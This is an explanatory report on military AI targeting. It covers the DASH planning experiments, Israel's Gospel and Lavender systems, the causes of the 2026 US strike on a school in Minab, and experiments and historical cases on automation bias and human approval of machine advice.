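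For DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. The timings reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) work out to 400 times as many plans per minute for the software as for human planners. In the same article, a general on the project warned that some of the software's plans would not work and that the mistakes were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software was about as accurate as human planners. The general's warning and the official account can both be true, because people also make unworkable plans.

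Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to look at everything one tool produced. In practice, a program also has to choose which solutions people see.

In DASH-3, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article for the Air Force wing involved, that fewer than half of the human plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 97 per cent of the best tool's.

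Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one junior airman had no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company that scored 97 per cent had first tidied every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could process, and the one-minute figure doesn't seem to include that human work. Producing plans is also only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

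Neither account of DASH-3 gives the number of participants, the number of plans or the scores of the weaker tools, and the Air Force evaluated its own experiment. Organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand. The tools are now more than a year old, though, and programs built on today's models would probably make fewer errors. A more lasting limit is that DASH-2 and DASH-3 tested decisions about how to carry out a mission, so their results don't show how well AI can judge whether a building is a barracks or a clinic.

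### When there is no time to spare

DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the war. Caine said in the briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) that American batteries and destroyers intercepted hundreds of the ballistic missiles. Hegseth said others were falling on hotels, airports and apartments in neighbouring countries, so a fast machine here protects civilians as well as soldiers.

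Speed also matters when the target is a mobile launcher, which can fire and drive away within minutes. If staff need an hour to pass a sighting through eight or nine systems, the launcher will survive to fire again, or the force will bomb the place it has left and whoever is there now. Faster handling therefore reduces the number of wrong strikes caused by old information. A fast system can also help call off a strike. If an analyst spots children at a site two minutes before impact, the warning is useful only if it reaches the pilot in time.

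The case for speed is equally good when troops are under fire. A platoon pinned down in a street needs somebody to work out which guns or aircraft can help, where the other friendly units are and which houses have people in them. Software can identify the available guns or aircraft in seconds, which leaves the commander more time to work out which houses are occupied.

The value of saved time also depends on how fast the opponent is. Ukraine already uses software to combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions, and Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are trying to shorten the time between seeing a target and firing at it. Suppose one side's artillery can find and hit an enemy battery in three minutes, and the other side needs ten. The slower side will lose its guns, however good its judgement. If both sides automate, much of the advantage may cancel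 out, but neither can safely go back to ten minutes unless the other does too.

None of this is a reason to hurry the check on an office block that will still be there next week.

### When the force sets the pace

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in a day and has 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift. (The 20 is an invented number.) Between them they have 240 hours, so:

time per target = (20 × 12 × 60) / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

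That leaves no time for meals or a second opinion. If two people have to review every target, each has about seven minutes. Checking every target for two hours would take 2,000 hours of work a day, or about 167 reviewers working 12-hour shifts.

A force that has really replaced 2,000 people with 20 could put 147 of them back to check targets and keep most of the gain. Its staff of 167 would still be less than a tenth of the number behind the 2003 cell. Finding the extra people might be harder than paying them. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism and recalled that he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017.

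Reviewers don't have to do all this work on the day of the strike, though. Over 100 working days before a war, the same 20 people could spend 24 hours on each of 1,000 targets. The number of strikes per day therefore doesn't measure how long reviewers spent on each target. Critics who calculate review time from that number assume that the work began the same day, but for the first day of strikes in Iran it had plainly begun earlier.

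There is a reasonable military case for striking prepared targets all at once, because surprise is lost after the first bomb, and hitting air defences and headquarters together protects the pilots who come next. The military can still check those targets months earlier, as long as somebody looks again before the attack, because buildings change use. The targets hit on the first day included a school in Minab, in a building that Iran's military had formerly used.

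Reviewers have less time to study targets found during the war. At the campaign's average pace of about 340 strikes a day, the 20 imaginary reviewers would have roughly 42 minutes per target, with no earlier months of study to draw on. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the Pentagon's push to deploy AI faster threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate the data. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

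### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza after October 2023 is the only case in which journalists reported actual review times. Of the two systems they described, Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The main worry about Gospel is the number of targets it can produce. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the illustration of human analysts who find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. The law never obliges an army to attack a lawful target. Armies have often held back because they ran out of targets, and software that ends the shortage also removes that restraint. Destruction could then be far greater even if every strike were lawful. Shereshevsky presents this as theory, and leaves open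 whether an army in a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without the software.

The best-known account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that had interviewed six intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, the 20 reviewers in the example above could review all 37,000 names in a single shift.

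The officers also said the army knew from a manual check of several hundred cases that about one name in ten was wrong. Responsible Statecraft calls this a 10 per cent false positive rate, which is misleading because a false positive rate is the share of harmless people who are wrongly marked. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza, so a rate of 10 per cent would have produced some 200,000 wrong names. The figure must instead be the share of marked people who were not militants, about 3,700 out of 37,000. The false positive rate would then be under 0.2 per cent, which would look excellent in a laboratory test but would still put thousands of the wrong people on a list for killing.

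The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It also said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

Later reporting has also cast doubt on the 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, judge that the first reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. They make this correction in a footnote to a study of another subject and cite a single article, which is weak evidence against the testimony of six officers. Even if they are right, the army would still have much to explain, because commanders who accept weaker evidence need less time to check it. Logs of how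 long each file stayed open on a reviewer's screen could settle how long the reviews took, but the army has not released any.

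## Why did the United States strike a school in Minab?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, but it had been a school for about ten years. Many people immediately blamed AI because the Pentagon was using Claude and the Maven Smart System in the campaign. Later reports have pointed to outdated records, rushed commanders, staff shortages and too much trust in software. There is no public evidence that a program proposed the school as a target.

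### How the school stayed on the target list

The school shares a block with buildings that the IRGC's navy uses, and its site was once part of the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, uses satellite images to describe how the two became separate between 2013 and 2016. A fence was added, the watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The school also had an online presence for years.

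The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still classed the building as military in its main target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

One analyst noticed the changes at Minab and flagged them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. In July 2026 Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about how a school could be on lists of verified targets when an analyst had raised doubts so long before (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

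Newer satellite pictures alone might not have prevented the strike. An often-repeated New York Times report said the imagery behind it was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a satellite picture from 2018 already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both dates are right, the old pictures already showed a school, and analysts either didn't study them or didn't recognise what they were looking at.

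The last chances to catch the error came shortly before the war. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed repeated alerts that intelligence on sites in Iran was out of date and needed checking. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, reportedly turned the DIA's entry into coordinates without comparing it with current images.

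### The morning of the strike

US officials said that air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school. Amnesty International reports that the provincial governor said the missiles arrived at 10.45. A UN fact-finding mission put the attack between 10.30 and 11.30.

The mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. After the first exploded on the lower floor, children went upstairs, and the second hit them there, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Just Security describes three missiles. It reports that after the first explosion the principal took the pupils to an interior prayer room and phoned parents to fetch them, and that the second missile hit that room. The accounts disagree about the number of missiles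 and the rooms, but in both, children who survived the first explosion died in the second. It is still unknown whether anybody looked at the result of the first strike before the second missile arrived.

The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school. It concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", so this was not a missile that missed the base. Whoever meant to hit the building may still have believed it was a naval facility. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not address that kind of error.

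The missiles were almost certainly American. Weapons specialists identified them as Tomahawks, which the United States is the only country in the war known to operate. The investigative group Bellingcat established that a video of one diving into the compound was filmed opposite the base. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that Israel was not aware of any strikes of its own in the area. President Trump at first blamed Iran without offering evidence.

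The death toll is less certain. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, searched dozens of sources to identify victims by name and reconstructed family trees to connect siblings and parents. The UN mission's count is almost the same as Airwars's and includes about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Some early reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March, gave higher figures.

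| Source of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission | At least 156 | About 120 |
| Airwars, updated in October | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Bloomberg, as relayed by Erfan | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, in March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The Iranian figure for children is about 45 higher than the others. Outsiders had trouble checking it because the Iranian authorities shut down the internet on the day of the attack and Amnesty could not reach witnesses or victims' families directly. The lower totals deserve more trust, although Airwars describes its own total as a minimum.

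### What is on the public record

The US government has published very little about the strike. In March Hegseth said that the military was still investigating and that it never targets civilians. CENTCOM declined to say whether AI had played a role. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The closest to an official admission is a statement that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base.

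In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, while unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, still had to base their legal analysis on the available evidence. The Pentagon does not seem to have released the report by early December.

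A post on a Duke University site, *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"*, defends the delay and points out that US forces struck more than 13,660 targets in the war. Assigning blame along a chain of analysts, officers, lawyers and commanders may well be complicated, but working out what happened seems to have been much easier. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, because "it was obviously old info". In July, the reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an official had told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

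The UN mission's report, published in September, is the fullest official document so far. The mission's three members, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, are independent experts whom the Human Rights Council first appointed to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They also found that it had acted recklessly and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports hall in the town of Lamerd, which killed 22 people and which the United States denies carrying out.

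"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also had much better evidence of what hit the school than of why. It had satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and 73 interviews for the report as a whole, but apparently no American targeting files. It cited civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely cause.

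Lawyers disagree about how serious the failure was. Just Security argued in March that a stale database entry fell well short of the intent a war-crimes conviction requires, and that a court martial for dereliction of duty was more realistic. It added that commanders were unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them of the error. CNN's report of bypassed alerts, published four months later, weakens that defence if true, though the alerts apparently concerned old intelligence in general and not this school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes a harder line, arguing that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of recklessness.

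The analyst's note, the bypassed alerts and the reliance on Maven come from journalists' reporting, most of it based on unnamed officials. None of it appears in any document the US government has released.

### Who or what failed?

The news site Semafor published the first detailed explanation on 18 March. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that the base would have been a deliberate target, picked in advance from a list that CENTCOM has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, so on this account it had little to do with a building already on the list. The analysts who maintained the list had missed both the changes in the images and the public information about the school.

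This fits with the entry having been wrong for a long time. We learn less from it about the final days before the strike, because Albergotti's sources were mostly describing normal practice. Normally, reviewers look over the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd they ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody could say whether they had done so for Minab. A week before Albergotti's report, The New York Times (2026) reported that people briefed on the preliminary inquiry still didn't know who had failed to verify the data.

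CNN's sources in July agreed that the data was old but said commanders had been in a position to know that. Two of them said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. A follow-up that month, carried by the Californian television station KEYT, added that the military had asked the DIA to take part in an initial, more superficial review and had forgone a more thorough one. This makes the decision look worse than if an analyst had carelessly overlooked a fence, because a commander who sees that the file is out of date and goes ahead has accepted a risk on behalf of whoever is in the building.

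In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Staff had more than 1,000 targets to strike in the first 24 hours, and they used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some people at CENTCOM reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes too far. The officials listed AI as one of several causes, and they said Maven failed to catch the bad intelligence, not that it chose the school as a target.

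Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir is right that the DIA created the wrong entry. But if staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had never promised, each side thought the other was responsible for it, and the command should have found that out before the war. After the strike, Palantir added a function to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. That shows the check was worth having, though it doesn't prove that the company had been obliged to provide it earlier.

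CNN's account, in which the software gave a warning, seems to contradict Bloomberg's, in which it gave none. They may be describing different systems, since CNN's sources spoke of alerts in databases and in the target-development platform, while Bloomberg's spoke of Maven. It would also help to know how many targets carried an alert. If nearly every file had one, commanders could not have used it to pick out Minab, but if only a few dozen did, staff could have checked them all in a few days.

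Stale data is by far the best-supported cause, because satellite images independently confirm it and every later account accepts it. The claim that warnings were bypassed is plausible but depends on three anonymous sources. The case against Maven comes from officials close to the review, but no public account reports how many people trusted the software to catch old intelligence or explains why they did. It also overlaps with the human explanation, because people decided to rely on the software. Whether users generally trust machines too much is a question for experiments.

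### What the staff cuts removed

In 2022 Congress wrote into law a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, part of a Pentagon effort to reduce civilian deaths from its strikes. The programme's specialists mapped where civilians were and analysed the risk to them before an attack. According to ProPublica, one of these specialists, a senior adviser named Bryant, worked under a supervisor who had been a targeter for a strike team and a UN war-crimes investigator. Bryant lost his job in the cuts of spring 2025, when Hegseth was making "lethality" the priority and the Pentagon dissolved the civilian-protection mission.

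According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon cut civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. In July, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported the same reduction. Senators complained in a letter quoted by TribLive that the cuts had left commands without what they needed to prevent civilian casualties. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

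The cuts removed people whose job was to look for civilians. A targeting analyst builds a case that a building is useful to the enemy, and a lawyer checks whether that case, as presented, meets the legal test. If the file wrongly describes a school as a naval facility, both can do their work properly and still approve the strike. A civilian-protection specialist starts by asking who lives, works or studies there now. The answer should also be used to update the no-strike list, which Lawfare argues US forces must keep current as part of their duty to take precautions.

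It is less clear that the old team would have saved the school. The building had been wrongly listed since about 2016, and nobody corrected the entry while the programme was growing. Ten people could not have examined all the targets in a thousand-target opening attack in the last two days before it, but they might have over a longer period. With 100 working days (an invented figure), ten people could spend one person's full day on each of 1,000 targets, while a single person would have to check ten a day. Even at that pace, the person could look at a recent photograph of each target. The cuts made it less likely that anybody would do so, but they didn't cause the original mistake.

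### What would have prevented the strike?

More time alone would have done little. The entry had been wrong for ten years, and the 2019 note had existed for more than six. Planners had been preparing the attack for months at least, and the United States and Israel chose the day it began. If CENTCOM was short of time in late February, it could have left unverified targets out of the first wave and struck them later. It would have lost some surprise, but the building would still have been there.

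A person taking a fresh look had a much better chance of catching the error. Comparing a current image with the file for each of 1,000 targets, at 20 minutes per target, would take about 333 hours, or less than a day and a half for a team of 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts. This check needed no informant in Minab or knowledge of Iranian society, since the playground was visible from space. The Joint Chiefs' advice against having intelligence agencies vet every target is understandable when an ordinary list runs to thousands. But a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip this vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign, and Shanahan, Project Maven's former chief, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

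People had reviewed the site before, though, and missed the school. Someone who opens a folder labelled as a naval base may well mistake a school for part of the base. It would probably be safer to show the image to an analyst who doesn't know the label and ask what the building is.

Linked databases would have shown every later reviewer the 2019 note. Someone would still have had to act on it, but a colleague's written doubt about this particular building is much harder to ignore than a general alert about old files. However, links only pass on what someone has already noticed, and there may be no such note about the next converted barracks.

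The argument for more capable AI is that software could notice when a target is a school. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have averted the disaster, and mentions that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The argument is strong because language models in February 2026 could easily search public sources for a school at known coordinates. One was already running inside Maven and only needed to be given the task.

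An automated search still has limits. Iran could label a barracks as a school on a public map, so a person would need to check whatever the software flagged. A search that finds nothing is also poor evidence that a building has no civilians in it, because a small clinic or a family home may leave no trace online. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already bypassed one set of alerts. A flag that names a school would be harder to dismiss, but only if the rules forbid approving the target until someone has resolved the flag.

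CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. CENTCOM also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report. No one has published a test of whether the new version would have caught the mistake at Minab. Maven still can't correct the DIA's master database, so a wrong entry can stay there for the next headquarters that uses it.

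In 1999, before military planners had language models, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map. Requiring a recent image and a search of public sources before approving any fixed target would address both the Belgrade and Minab strikes, whether a person or a program does the checking.

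## Do people check the machine's advice or follow it?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the Minab strike. Trusting a machine too little can also kill people, and an instruction that corrects one of these problems may worsen the other.

### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows that the advice is wrong. It can lead people to act, as when an officer orders a strike on a tractor because the screen labels it a missile launcher. It can also lead them not to act, as when the software raises no alert and so nobody checks whether a building is a school. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

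A person can follow wrong advice without being biased. If an analyst recognises launchers seven times in ten and a program does so nineteen times in twenty, the analyst should usually defer to the program, and will occasionally be wrong as a result. The bias lies in ignoring evidence that was there to see. Let *p* be the chance that the reviewer is right about a yes-or-no question, and *m* the chance that the machine is right. If their mistakes are independent, then whenever they disagree:

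chance that the machine is right = *m*(1 − *p*) / (*m*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*))

The formula helps to explain why the rare mistakes of a good machine are hard to catch. Suppose a reviewer who is right nine times in ten checks 1,000 recommendations. If the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, the two disagree 260 times, and the reviewer is right in 180 of those cases. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, they disagree 108 times, and the reviewer is right in only nine. A sensible person who is wrong in eleven objections out of twelve stops objecting, and then all ten of the machine's errors go through.

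Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The better machine is still safer. In the example, the reviewer of the 80 per cent machine misses 20 of its 200 errors, twice as many as the 99 per cent machine makes with nobody checking it. The reviewer's objections to the better machine are still useful, as long as they are treated as a reason to look more closely and not as the final decision. A closer look at the 108 cases the reviewer objects to could catch nine of the machine's ten errors.

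### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence about the military comes from the same paper by Kahn and colleagues, who surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each cadet had ten scored rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer. After the cadet answered, a "team member" usually offered advice, which was randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

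For comparison, Kahn and colleagues took 702 civilians from a nine-country survey that had used the same task in 2022. They chose people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

| | Cadets, 2025 | Civilians, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
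| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

Elsewhere the paper gives lower rates of switching, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians, without explaining why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the software was better calibrated. They suggest military education as a likely reason, though they say they can't prove it.

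The practice scores cast doubt on this reading. With two possible answers, the civilians' 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Since the advice was right about half the time, the formula above gives the adviser a 48 per cent chance of being right when it disagreed with a typical civilian, but only 23 per cent when it disagreed with a typical cadet. Switching therefore barely reduced the civilians' accuracy. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice simply because they could identify the aircraft.

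Kahn and colleagues partly address this with the model estimates in the table, which adjust for practice scores and still show the gap. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill. In the full nine-country sample, people who did better in practice were less likely to switch.

The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds, against 4.6 per cent), while the label made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in the experiment the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right. In the field, this habit would protect people only if the label was accurate.

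The result on algorithm aversion is much weaker. According to the paper, both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the rejections seem to include cases where people's first answer was already right. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, which would give about 524 easier rounds with advice, very close to the 516 in the analysis. So the paper probably classed cadets as averse to algorithms when they correctly answered "enemy", received matching advice from the AI and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own judgement.

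They also argue that the three years between the surveys don't matter, because the aircraft task is the same and most people still know little about AI. This is hard to accept where young people with a university education are concerned, because the earlier survey was done in the year that ended with the launch of ChatGPT. The paper attributes part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to tools released since then. The groups also differed in their share of men, which was 72 per cent among the cadets and 43 per cent among the civilians. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

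The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks for finishing it, whatever they answered. They were not working through hundreds of files on a night shift, and a wrong answer hurt no one. The study supports the modest claim that trained young people can usually resist bad advice when the evidence is in front of them.

### Other experiments

The full nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) covered about 9,000 adults. People with the least background in AI were slightly wary of its advice, people with a modest background followed it most, and reliance fell among those who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. Like the cadet paper's switching rates, their main measure counts every change of answer, whether for better or worse, so it reflects reliance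 more than error. The effect is also small, and everything they recorded about a person barely helped to predict a particular choice.

The most persuasive adviser in that survey was a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, people followed an AI more readily than they followed a human.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more alarming result. In the first experiment, 135 people played drone operators after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol as either an enemy or a civilian site. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol. Each participant had to say from memory whether it showed an enemy or a civilian site, hear a humanoid robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether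 to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards than before, so they seem to have followed the advice without being convinced by it.

The 58 per cent counts only cases in which the adviser disagreed, whereas the cadets' 8 per cent includes rounds in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so the two figures measure different things. The participants also couldn't check the advice, because the symbol was gone, and they had no information about how often the robot was right. By the formula, someone who remembers correctly 72 per cent of the time and assumes that a robot is right 90 per cent of the time should side with the robot when they disagree, because on that assumption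 it would be right in 78 per cent of disagreements. The participants' error was to assume the robot was competent when nobody had shown that it was. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend the task to model real military procedure, in which an analyst can usually look at the picture again.

Advice can also change what people think is right. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, in almost the same proportion with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended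 protecting civilians, 28 of those thirty changed their answer again.

The task had no correct answer, so following the advice wasn't an error. There was also no group that got no advice, so it is hard to say how many people would have changed their minds anyway. But the task resembles a proportionality judgement, in which no later fact will prove the adviser wrong. The results were similar for the human and the robot, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to machines, though 21 people is a small group.

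Evidence on serving officers is thinner. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko that measured attitudes to AI in the US military. They say this line of work shows that military people trust AI in theory but are cautious about how to use and oversee it. Officers' stated views on a hypothetical system may not match how they would use a real one to work through a queue of files. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with sergeants and mid-career officers, who might do better than cadets because of experience or worse because of habit.

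### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later. Kahn and colleagues use the disaster to illustrate the harm of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

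The Navy's inquiry gave a slightly different account. Aegis had recorded the right altitude and a civilian transponder code, but the crew had to work out from these what the aircraft was. One operator reported a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft at the airfield. Others then interpreted what they saw as an attack by a fighter, which led to the false report that the aircraft was descending. The inquiry blamed stress and unconscious distortion of the data. On this account, the crew misread correct data because they saw what they expected to see, not because they distrusted the machine.

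In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American Hornet, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated tracking and identification made errors and the organisation tended to use automatic settings by default.

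The British inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if it had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

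Telling the *Vincennes* crew to trust their system more might have saved 290 people, but much the same instruction to the Patriot crews contributed to three deaths. Both crews needed a quick way to check a doubtful reading against an independent source. The *Vincennes* had such a source nearby in the captain of the frigate *Sides*, who was watching the same aircraft and had judged that it was no threat.

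### Does approval amount to control?

American commanders say that a human always makes the final decision to fire. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, heard witnesses challenge the value of that assurance on 16 September 2026, at a hearing announced in its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

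Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), signed by more than 200 groups and individuals, called on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain". The signatories believe a human in the loop cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting, according to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*. US federal law does not clearly bar AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

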